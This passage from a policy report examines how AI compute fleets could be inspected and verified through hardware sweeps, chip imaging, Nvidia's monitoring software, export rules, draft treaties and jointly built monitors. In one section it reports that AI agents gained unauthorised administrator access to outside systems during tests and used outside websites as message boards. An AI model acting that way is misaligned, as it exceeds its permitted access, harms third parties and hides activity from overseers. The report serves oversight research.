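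The rolling figures are too low if the fleet is training large models, because withdrawing one server can interrupt a job that uses thousands of others. Suppose each group that inspectors withdraw stops a 10,000-chip training run for ten minutes while a spare takes over. If inspectors withdraw 20 servers at a time, the 625 interruptions cost $3.1 million, far more than the idle servers themselves. Larger groups mean fewer interruptions, but each server then waits longer for the rest of its group. With *b* servers in each group, the inspection costs roughly this many chip-hours:

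2,500 × *b* + 20.8 million / *b*

The first term is the time servers spend switched off, and the second is the time lost to interruptions. The total is lowest, at $1.4 million, with about 90 servers. Meta uses a similar trade-off to set the size of its maintenance groups.

The right choice depends on what inspectors are looking for. A rolling sweep with cameras at the doors should be enough to find misplaced chips, since accelerators are hard to move unseen. A verifier needs isolation or a full shutdown to remove an AI agent that has spread through the fleet's network.

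### How long it takes to image a chip

Laboratory imaging is much slower than any other stage. Imaging an H100's processor at the speed of Fonseca and colleagues' X-ray instrument would take more than 3,400 years.

An electron microscope is faster, though it destroys the chip. Imaging one layer of an 800-square-millimetre processor, with points 5 nanometres apart, requires 3.2 × 10¹³ points. At 20 million points a second, that would take roughly 19 days, so a chip with 100 layers would take one microscope about five years. The upper layers would take less time because their wires are wider and need less detail, but polishing the chip and repeating poor images would add time.

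Baker and colleagues describe three ways to divide the work, without estimating times or prices for any of them:

- **By layer.** The laboratory takes one chip for each layer, polishes each chip down to a different depth and images them all at once.
- **By sample.** It images the same layer of several chips at once. It needs several samples anyway to remove noise from the images.
- **Within a layer.** It uses a microscope with many electron beams, or cuts the chip into slices for several microscopes. Baker and colleagues cite a machine with 260,000 beams, though that one makes the masks for chip production and does not take images.

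Dividing the work by layer among 100 chips and 100 microscopes reduces the imaging time from five years to 19 days. The chips would cost $3 million at Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 each, and the microscopes $100 million at an assumed $1 million each. The resulting image is a composite of 100 different chips, so it can reveal an alteration that every chip in a production batch shares. If only one of the 100 chips is altered, and only in one layer, the laboratory has just a 1% chance of imaging that layer of that chip.

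Adding microscopes shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total microscope time, which becomes a problem for larger samples. Fully imaging the 299 chips needed to detect alterations in 1% of the fleet would take 100 microscopes about 15 years. Imaging only the security module would take them about 55 days if the module filled 1% of the processor. Multi-beam microscopes would reduce the total microscope time if their images were as sharp as those from a single beam.

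Inspectors would finish at the site long before the laboratory reported its results. They could issue a provisional finding after a month and a finding about the circuits later. Until then, the operator should keep records of which servers hold chips from the sampled batches, so that inspectors can find those chips if the laboratory discovers an alteration.

### What a first search can miss

A hardware sweep shows the fleet's current condition. Investigators have to search records to find out what ran on it earlier, and two cases from 2026 suggest that such searches can take months.

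On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic says it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI system looks through the records, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

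The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August, while gathering material for METR, and they included a fourth incident from about seven months earlier, in January. The Indian Express (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had found a password on an outside machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and changed the system's settings. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

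Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth incident because it didn't cover the records containing it, so reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed it. Anthropic found the missing set while preparing to show its records to an outsider. A verifier should therefore establish which records exist before examining them, just as it counts chips before testing them.

In the OpenAI case, independent researchers discovered that agents linked to the company had used at least ten outside websites as message boards between May and July, The Indian Express reported in September. The agents did not hack those sites. OpenAI said it had not identified other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face attack. Some of the message-board activity had gone undisclosed for two to four months, whereas OpenAI had noticed the Hugging Face intrusion within about a week of its end.

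Operators have to keep logs for longer than such delays. If an operator had deleted its logs after 90 days, an investigation in August would have had none from January. A verifier could ask for at least a year of logs, with copies on a system that the operator's servers can't alter. The verifier should also treat a search that finds nothing as provisional, and search again when someone reports a new kind of incident.

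### Preparation takes longer than the sweep

A month-long sweep assumes that trained inspectors, checked software and working sensors are ready on the first day. Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and introduce many of the necessary tools:

| What the verifier needs | Time to design and introduce | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year | High |
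| Chip identities that are hard to forge | 1–3 years | High |
| Sensors for chip activity | 1–3 years | High |
| Tamper-evident chips, including seals and cameras | 1–5 years | High |
| Location checks from signal delay | 2–4 years | High |
| Re-running parts of declared training | 1–5 years | Medium |
| Computing facility that both sides trust | 1–6 years | Medium |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure added to each chip | 2–5 years | Medium |

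"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that the tool needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. They call their assumptions very optimistic because they imagine political support comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. They describe the estimates as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them.

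The estimates date from November 2024, but nobody has fully started the project, so the two years since can't be subtracted from them. Some may now be too low. Scher and Thiergart expected mass production of activity sensors to take many months or a couple of years, based on a world total of a few million high-performance AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a more recent Epoch AI count of 20.2 million.

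Security features built into new chips spread even more slowly, because it takes more than a year for new chips to make up most of the world's computing capacity. Equipment added to existing chips avoids that wait. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure processor used only to confirm a chip's location might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Installation requires another visit to every server. If each visit took two hours, the 20 teams in the example would need 78 days, four times as long as the inspection.

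Baker and colleagues recommend starting with development and pilot projects, then having the best available testers attack the devices, and only then mass-producing them. This order adds time at the start but reduces the risk of installing 100,000 devices with the same flaw. They also warn that an independent inspection body may take longer to set up than mutual inspections between two countries.

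Counting chips and opening servers requires much less preparation, and Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments agreed to them. An operator can spread the first sweep over time by having new servers inspected as they arrive. Dixit and colleagues report that rack assemblers typically test racks for a few days to a week, and that operators then test them for a few hours to two days before putting them into use. Inspectors could photograph and seal the servers during those tests, before the accelerators start generating revenue.

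## Getting chip makers and cloud providers to agree

Inspectors need both the chip maker and the cloud provider to cooperate in a sweep. The cloud provider controls access to the data centre but can't vouch for the firmware, so inspectors also need the chip maker to confirm the chips' signatures. Both companies have reasons to refuse, but governments can penalise them if they do.

### What each party controls and fears

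| Party | What it can offer or withhold | What it fears |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Secret keys, firmware, sales records, new chips | Exposing its designs; customers suspecting a back door |
| Cloud provider | Entry to the building, logs, the terms of customer contracts | Breaking promises of confidentiality; idle machines; legal liability |
| Government | Export licences, public contracts, penalties | Chips reaching an adversary; buyers turning to foreign suppliers |

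A chip maker that helps inspectors search for hardware Trojans has to show them design plans that would be valuable to its competitors. It can limit the exposure by showing only the security module's plans, in a room it controls, but inspectors then learn nothing about the rest of the chip.

A neocloud that has agreed to keep a customer's work private can't let inspectors copy that customer's network traffic. The right to inspect therefore has to be in the rental contract before the customer signs. A neocloud that rents machines for three months at a time could add the clause to nearly all its contracts within a few months, but one that has leased everything to a single AI developer for five years would need that developer's consent.

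Downtime is also partly a contractual problem. If a provider guarantees 99.5% availability for a server, the server can be offline for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. A half-hour inspection fits within that limit, but a 4.5-hour inspection with reinstallation does not. Providers commonly exclude scheduled maintenance from such guarantees, so they could count inspections as maintenance, but only if they know the date in advance.

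According to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), a data-centre company that only houses its tenants' servers can be liable under US export law if restricted chips or sanctioned users are in the building. Most violations don't require intent. The maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. At $30,000 per accelerator, the maximum for 1,000 chips would be $60 million.

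An inspection may uncover facts that expose an operator to legal liability. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department now considers renting advanced chips to Chinese companies to have been illegal since 2023, although many firms had thought it was allowed. An operator that opens three years of logs to inspectors could give them evidence against itself. Even if an auditor promises to keep the logs confidential, only the government can promise not to prosecute. Without that promise, operators have a reason to delete old records that investigators would need after an AI incident.

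### The back-door dispute

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a slower chip designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain alleged back doors, meaning hidden ways to enter or control a chip. It cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a back door in the H20.

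Nvidia denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in the August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could find and use, and that no government should require one. He accepted optional software, such as tools for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the owner controls it. Nvidia took the same position when it presented Fleet Intelligence. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports the company's assurance that its GPUs have no remote shut-off or built-in physical tracker.

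Nvidia's distinction between reporting and remote shut-off is useful for inspections, because nearly every check needs a chip to report something and none requires a remote shut-off. But it is hard to prove to a suspicious customer that a chip has no remote shut-off. The published code of the Fleet Intelligence agent doesn't help, because it doesn't show what is in the chip's circuits or firmware. Only Nvidia can sign that firmware, so a customer may also worry that a future update will add a shut-off, though the customer's own staff would normally have to install it.

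An inspection agreement could reduce suspicion by banning remote shut-off and letting the operator test each firmware update before installing it. Sensors outside the chip avoid much of the problem, because a coil around a power cable can't send the chip a command. Its readings still raise privacy concerns, though.

Nvidia now has less to lose in China than it did in 2025. It has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Suspicion that its software exists partly to help American officials could still cost Nvidia sales elsewhere. A cloud company in Malaysia or Germany might also hesitate to run it.

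### How Fleet Intelligence became a condition

NVIDIA introduced the monitoring software in December 2025, describing it as "opt-in" in the title of its blog post. On 6 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. Other customers could still decline. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software.

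Under the condition for partners, the cloud company gave Nvidia data on its chips, including their location, in exchange for Nvidia's public endorsement and better access to scarce chips. The wider requirement looks less like an exchange, because a foreign neocloud presumably has to enrol just to remain a customer. The software is free, so the company mainly gives up information.

Some companies may still see a benefit. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US company that sells Nvidia systems and has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly promise to use the software if that helped its customers get approval for chips. He also worried that the new US export rules would delay honest customers who had already passed background checks, and that they could end up "vilifying an entire region".

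Nvidia left much of the enforcement open:

- It gave no start date and no penalty for refusing, as TecnoAndroid and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* noted.
- It did not define "non-US Neocloud". The term could cover a foreign company's data centre in Texas, an American company's data centre in Malaysia, or both.
- After the report of 6 November it had not clarified whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status, according to Tom's Hardware.
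- It promised to continue checking customers' sites after delivery, without saying how often or who would see the results.

Nvidia has also reportedly set conditions that the software doesn't check. Tom's Hardware relays reports that the company halved its list of pre-approved Asian buyers and required cloud providers to sell at least 51% of the computing they sell to customers outside China. To verify that percentage, Nvidia would need the providers' customer records, because a chip's location and serial number don't show who is renting it.

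Nvidia says the software is for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, and for combating smuggling and diversion. A neocloud could pass every such audit while an AI agent on its servers broke into someone else's network. A safety check could probably reuse the software's power and activity readings, but the operator and its customers would first have to agree to that use.

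### Laws, rules and accords in December 2026

Public measures range from tracking individual chips to promises about how AI developers run their companies.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Not yet law; cleared for the final defence bill | Hardware, through the location or inventory of exported chips |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | In force since 19 November | Hardware, through sales, deliveries and rentals |
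| Conditions in the Gulf chip deals | Agreed in May 2025 | Hardware, through security and reporting terms for selected buyers |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September; voluntary | Developers' conduct |
| Illinois's audit law | State law | Developers' conduct |

The Chip Security Act comes closest to the checks described in earlier sections. Eastland reports that it would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved a version in March. That version would also require chip makers to report credible signs of diversion and the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

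Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill on 3 December. Both chambers still have to vote, but the act will probably become law because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. In November the Trump administration had discussed the act and two related bills with lawmakers without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

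Nvidia already has a product to offer if the department accepts inventory software that runs on the operator's own server, but much of the equipment in use may not qualify if the department insists on a location signed by the chip. Nvidia and other members of an industry group had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November weakens that objection more for counting chips than for locating them, because the known method of locating them is imprecise.

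The Commerce Department's rule has two main parts. The first applies worldwide. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The second part requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts American companies that report their transactions every month.

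The worldwide part also covers chips already in use. If a data centre starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company, it needs a licence, even though the chips never move. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The rule relies on customer records instead of measurements for enforcement. The supplier must collect evidence of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't provide it, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before proceeding, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises suppliers that the government will presume they knew of a forbidden use. A data centre that refuses to answer questions can therefore lose its supply of chips, which is a stronger sanction than any Nvidia has announced for refusing its software.

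Customer records show who rents the chips but not what they use them for. The rule exempts computing power that a company uses exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, if the company files with BIS. Checking a company's claim would require the methods from the sections on power and re-running, and nothing in the published summaries suggests that BIS plans to use them. The monthly reports list product names, quantities and destinations but apparently no serial numbers, so an inspector could compare them with the total number of chips at a site but not with individual chips.

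The limit also suits export control better than AI safety. 750 H100s running at the speed assumed earlier would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strictest of the proposed training limits, in about 39 days. An American or European customer could rent any number of chips without triggering the rule.

*Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that Dell, Super Micro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mentions import restrictions and tighter chip licensing as possible responses to governments that tolerate evasion. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose GPU imports and power use. The two figures could be roughly checked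 against each other. If a site declared 5,000 H100s but steadily drew 10 MW, about twice what those chips need, its operator would have to explain the difference.

The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it the missing authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the rule appears to assert a wider power than the agency had claimed before. The House has passed the bill, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), and Nvidia supports legislation that would give the rule a firmer legal basis. Until the bill becomes law, a data centre that loses business because of the rule could argue in court that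 BIS lacked the authority to issue it.

The United States has used chip access as a bargaining tool in the Gulf. Its 2025 deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia allowed large exports of advanced chips in return for strict security and reporting requirements, which Mondaq describes as applying to a select group of users. The November rule continues this approach by requiring a licence for the Emirates but exempting transactions involving only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Such terms apply to the hardware itself, because the buyer accepts them to get it. They could also be a model for safety inspections, since a government could require a firmware check or a power meter as a condition of approval.

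President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Although Nvidia signed it, the accord is not an agreement on chips. Illinois's audit law is also aimed at AI developers, and a right to examine a developer's safety practices doesn't automatically include the servers the developer rents from someone else.

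### What an inspection agreement has to settle

Cloud providers already undergo outside audits. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm tests whether a provider's security controls work as described, often over several months. For certification under the international standard ISO 27001, auditors assess how a company manages information security and return every year. These audits help customers decide whether to trust a provider with their data. An auditor might check that the company removes former employees' passwords promptly, but would not normally test whether a GPU is doing undeclared work.

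In a SOC 2 audit, the provider's management describes the system to be audited, so management can leave out a building. An inspection agreement should instead start from the chip maker's sales records and cover every accelerator sold to the company or its affiliates, including spares and boards away for repair. It also has to specify whether inspectors will check the chips' location, integrity, workloads or all three.

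Security audits are scheduled, but hardware inspections also need to be triggered by events. These triggers should be objective enough that nobody can dispute whether one has occurred during an emergency. Examples are an unexplained shortage of more than 0.5% of the declared chips, a failed firmware check that the operator can't explain within two days, and an AI agent gaining administrator access to a cluster. Only the last is specifically about AI safety, and an agreement written for export control would probably leave it out.

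How much notice an inspector should give depends on the check. An auditor can announce a document review weeks ahead, but an inspector who gives that much notice of a hardware check may find the evidence gone. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that about $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025, Exame reports. A day's notice is acceptable for a hardware count if cameras cover the doors, but requests for firmware reports should come without warning.

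Cloud providers usually choose and pay their own security auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to upset them. Nvidia has a similar conflict of interest when it inspects its customers' sites, because finding that chips had been diverted would embarrass it. One remedy is for the operator and the verifier to agree on a list of qualified firms, choose one at random for each inspection, and pay it from a shared fund. The firms should have no competing cloud or chip business.

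Providers typically share SOC 2 reports with customers under a confidentiality agreement. Inspection records are more sensitive because they can reveal how a model works. Only the test results should leave the site, while the raw recordings stay there under joint control and are deleted on a fixed date. The inspection agreement also has to limit what the verifier may do with its findings. For example, operators will want to know beforehand whether inspectors looking for an escaped AI agent would have to report an old export violation they came across.

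Hardware inspections can idle servers, which SOC 2 audits rarely do. If the operator bears the whole cost of idle machines, inspectors have no reason to be quick, and if the verifier bears it, inspectors may cut corners. The two could agree on a free allowance of idle time, say 0.1% of the fleet's chip-hours a year. For 100,000 accelerators that is 876,000 chip-hours, worth $2.6 million at $3 an hour. It would cover a rolling sweep with reinstallation, which costs $1.35 million in lost rent, but not isolating one hall a day, which costs $7.2 million. The verifier would pay for anything above the allowance unless it found a violation.

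When inspectors and a provider dispute a test result, the server has to stay sealed to preserve the evidence, so delay does more harm than in a security audit, where the two sides can argue over a report's wording for weeks. Sealing 1% of the servers in a fleet of 100,000 accelerators for a week would idle 1,000 accelerators and lose the operator about $500,000 in rent. To limit such losses, the agreement could name a technical referee to re-run the disputed test within a fixed number of days. If the referee missed the deadline, inspectors could keep the suspect part and release the rest of the server.

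**Consequences.** A poor SOC 2 report mainly costs a provider customers. For inspections, the penalty has to outweigh the expected gain from cheating. Suppose a violator earns $26 million by renting out 1,000 undeclared chips for a year, and the verifier has a 40% chance of detecting them. The penalty must then exceed:

$26 million / 0.4 = $65 million

The civil penalty of up to twice the chips' value, $60 million in this case, would fall slightly short, though prison sentences and the loss of future supply could make up the difference. Minor errors need a much lighter response. Operators should pay less for a missing chip they report themselves than for one inspectors discover, or they will have no reason to report it.

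ISO 27001 certificates normally last three years, which is longer than a generation of accelerators stays current. The parties to an inspection agreement need to review it sooner than that so they can replace tests that no longer work. The agreement should also require an operator that withdraws to give enough notice for a final sweep. A sweep takes about a month, so three months' notice would be a reasonable minimum.

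### Whether voluntary terms are enough

Speed is the main argument for voluntary terms. Nvidia extended its condition from partners in one region to neoclouds outside the United States in less than four weeks. The Chip Security Act, which dates from 2025, was still not law in early December 2026. A company can also correct a badly designed requirement in its next contract, while a legislature may need years. Nvidia also has strong leverage over any neocloud that wants to grow, because it controls the supply of chips the neocloud rents out.

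But Nvidia announced the requirement one day before Huang was due to answer questions from three House committees about suspected diversion, The Korea Times reported. A year earlier, it had led a successful lobbying campaign, with White House support, against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. The episode is therefore better evidence that a threat of legislation works than that companies will act without one. Nvidia could quickly drop the requirement if the threat fades.

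Commercial pressure also has little effect on several kinds of operator. One that already has all the chips it needs can ignore a threat to withhold more. Google and Amazon design some of their own accelerators, so no outside supplier can set conditions on those chips. A smuggler who buys through a shell company does not apply for partner status. These gaps are serious for a safety measure because operators are less likely to volunteer the more they have to hide.

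Laws also have limits. Exporting the most advanced chips to China was already illegal when the alleged smuggling took place, so the problem was detecting violations. A law requiring a tracking mechanism will achieve little if altered software can feed the mechanism false data. American law also depends on a link to American technology or business, so it largely can't reach a company running Huawei chips in China.

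The two approaches work better together, because officials can learn more from a refusal when most companies enrol voluntarily. If 950 of 1,000 neoclouds accept inspections, officials can concentrate on the other 50, and the Commerce rule shows how the law can treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign. This puts pressure on companies that stay out, but the agreement still needs surprise checks and real penalties for companies that join and then cheat.

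Even operators willing to admit inspectors may need a law. A neocloud can't change a five-year customer contract on its own, and an auditor can't protect it from prosecution for past violations recorded in its logs. A statute could override the contract's confidentiality clause for a narrowly defined inspection and offer leniency to operators that disclose past violations. For AI safety, the law would also have to establish a right to check what work the chips are doing. None of the measures described here, whether in force or before Congress, does that. The Chip Security Act covers where chips are, and the remote-access rule covers who rents them.

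## Monitoring under agreements between governments

Laws and contracts work only if the government enforcing them wants violations found. Under an agreement between rival governments, the verifier must allow for the possibility that the operator's own state is helping it cheat. A state can order a chip maker to sign altered firmware or omit a shipment from its sales records. It can have a cloud provider keep two sets of logs, and the national auditor who checks those logs may answer to the same ministers. It can also put servers on a military base and keep inspectors out.

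Scher and Thiergart assume a well-resourced state adversary throughout. Checks that rely on a vendor's keys or an auditor from the same country lose much of their value against such an adversary. Their main answer is to give inspectors access to the site, since a visit can often substitute for a technical method that isn't ready.

The verifier can also compare records from companies in different countries. Suppose an American chip maker declares 1 million accelerators, each with six stacks of memory, but the three companies that make such memory have shipped it 6.9 million stacks. Even if 5% of the stacks were wasted, the rest would be enough for about 92,000 more accelerators than declared. To hide them, the American government would also need false records from the memory makers, two of which are South Korean. This comparison is weaker against China if Chinese companies make both the accelerators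 and the memory.

### A draft ban on the largest training runs

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it, potentially for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

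The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring, with only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

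The draft also requires owners to move their chips into monitored facilities if they have more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or connected by fast links. Sixteen H100s, or two ordinary servers, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no individuals. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but they could pass 10²³ in six months and 10²² in 18 days. The chip limit therefore protects the main ban much better than it protects the two lower thresholds.

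To find existing chips, the coalition would combine mandatory reports, supply-chain records, electricity data, intelligence and challenge inspections (visits to sites that one side suspects). At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. If engineers later developed tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips, inspectors could visit less often and permit more kinds of work.

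When inspectors can't establish what a set of chips is doing, the operator has to switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. If doubt remains, the last resort is to shut down the whole facility. Koopmanschap and Barten consider that reliable, because all the chips are in monitored facilities and the operator can cut the power to each facility from a single point. The switch-off rule also gives operators good reason to help inspectors develop better tests, since an operator with 100,000 idle accelerators would lose $7.2 million a day. Enforcement would be difficult if the operator were a government that said it needed the chips for its defence.

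### A less restrictive scheme

Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification for whatever rules states might agree on. One example rule would let developers keep training larger models but require tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build weapons of mass destruction, before large-scale release.

| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Scheme by Baker and colleagues |
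|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Check compliance with agreed rules on models, data and code |
| Smallest use of interest | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or 10²² operations | Thousands of high-end chips for several months |
| Location of chips | Monitored facilities | Any declared data centre |
| AI research | Restricted | Outside its scope |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a third proposal, by Harack and colleagues, in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compare eight proposals, place it roughly between the other two. The proposal includes approval before training runs and limits on the speed of network links, but it does not include remote shut-off or require chips to be moved to monitored sites. Of the eight, only the draft by Scher and colleagues would require moving the chips.

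The looser scheme would be easier for companies to accept, but inspectors couldn't use it to enforce the stricter ban. About 300 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over three months, and Baker and colleagues don't try to detect a group that small. Their scheme suits governments that want assurance about the biggest projects, but those that believe a single hidden training run could be catastrophic would need something closer to the draft ban, which is far more intrusive.

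### How inspectors counted warheads they couldn't see

Nuclear inspectors have long had to confirm facts about weapons without learning how the weapons work. New START, the US–Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile. The hosts opened its front section and covered each warhead, so that the inspectors could count the objects but not see their design. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

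Inspectors can count covered warheads without seeing their shape, which is the secret. AI inspectors need questions they can similarly answer without learning secrets, such as whether a re-run matched the declaration or whether a chip had any power. Questions about what a model can do are harder, because the answer may itself be a secret.

Monitors that compare a chip's current with recordings of permitted work resemble an older method used to verify the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which had three warheads, but not the similar-looking SS-25, which had one. Inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the wall of a closed missile canister and compared the pattern with agreed reference measurements, so they could tell the missiles apart without opening the canister.

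A precise instrument may reveal too much, so Britain and Norway began work in 2007 on an "information barrier". A detector measures radiation from a sealed container, and electronics compare the result with an agreed standard. The inspector sees only a green or red light. Norway has no nuclear weapons and may not learn how to make them, so the light had to reveal only whether the result met the standard. The two countries tested the idea in exercises with a harmless radioactive source, not in treaty inspections of real warheads.

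New START also shows how easily inspectors can lose access. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. An AI agreement that relied only on on-site inspections would have the same weakness.

### A monitoring device that both sides can trust

An information barrier creates a problem of its own, because the inspector has to believe the light. If the host built the device, it might always show green. If the inspector built it, it might secretly record the measurements. A power meter or network tap in a data centre raises the same two suspicions. Neither side can resolve them alone, but they can work through the following steps together:

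1. **Design.** Engineers from both countries agree on a published design that is as simple as possible. It has no radio and runs one fixed program. It uses older chips, whose large circuits are easier to photograph and compare with the plans.
2. **Manufacture.** Both sides watch production, or each makes half the parts. They build more devices than they need.
3. **Selection.** Each side picks some finished devices at random and takes them home to dismantle.
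4. **Custody.** Both sides put seals on the remaining devices, store them under shared cameras, and install them together.
5. **Disposal.** Used devices stay in the host country or go through a shredder, because they may contain secrets.

Because of the last step, the inspector can't take home the device that made the measurements and has to judge it by others from the same batch. The selection must therefore be random and come before installation.

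For the example fleet of 100,000 accelerators, the two sides need 125 power meters, one for each row of servers. Suppose they build 185, and each side takes 30 apart. If the host has secretly altered 19 of the 185, the inspector's 30 will include at least one of them about 97% of the time. If the host has altered only one, the inspector will miss it 84% of the time.

One altered meter could be enough to hide 10²⁴ operations, because each row has 800 accelerators and 800 H100s could perform that many in about 36 days. The host would still have to find out which row the altered meter went to, so the two sides should assign meters to rows by lot and hide any markings. A second meter of a different design on the same row would help more, because the host would have to alter both.

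### A two-country verifier or an international one

Two governments that inspect each other can begin sooner than an international agency, and fewer people see their secrets. Each also judges the evidence for itself. But when one accuses the other, no neutral party can settle the dispute, and other countries have little reason to believe either. Neither government can inspect chips in Malaysia or the Gulf unless the governments there agree.

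The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in well over a hundred countries, and governments that would dismiss an American or Chinese claim take its findings seriously. But it has to persuade states to let it in. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites without detecting the country's secret weapons programme. After this failure, the agency sought wider rights to visit undeclared sites, but each country has to accept those rights separately.

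Scher and colleagues combine the two forms. Under their draft, an international technical body would run the inspections, and an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would supervise it. The two countries would also keep their own means of verification, such as satellites. This arrangement reflects which countries have the most AI computing. However, the council approves challenge inspections and decides by consensus, so on a plain reading either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

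The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. But no member had requested one in the convention's first quarter-century. Governments may have feared a retaliatory request, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. An AI agreement could reduce that fear by also giving each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits that need no accusation, as New START did.

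### Whistleblowers and staff interviews

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them well before the devices are ready. A whistleblower programme's effectiveness depends mostly on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 such people, the chance of at least one report that year is 98%. With 20, it is 33%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government could lower the chances by choosing staff for their loyalty, threatening their families or telling most of them a cover story. A frontier training project needs many specialists, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the necessary skills. Inspectors would therefore have a fairly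 short list of people to track.

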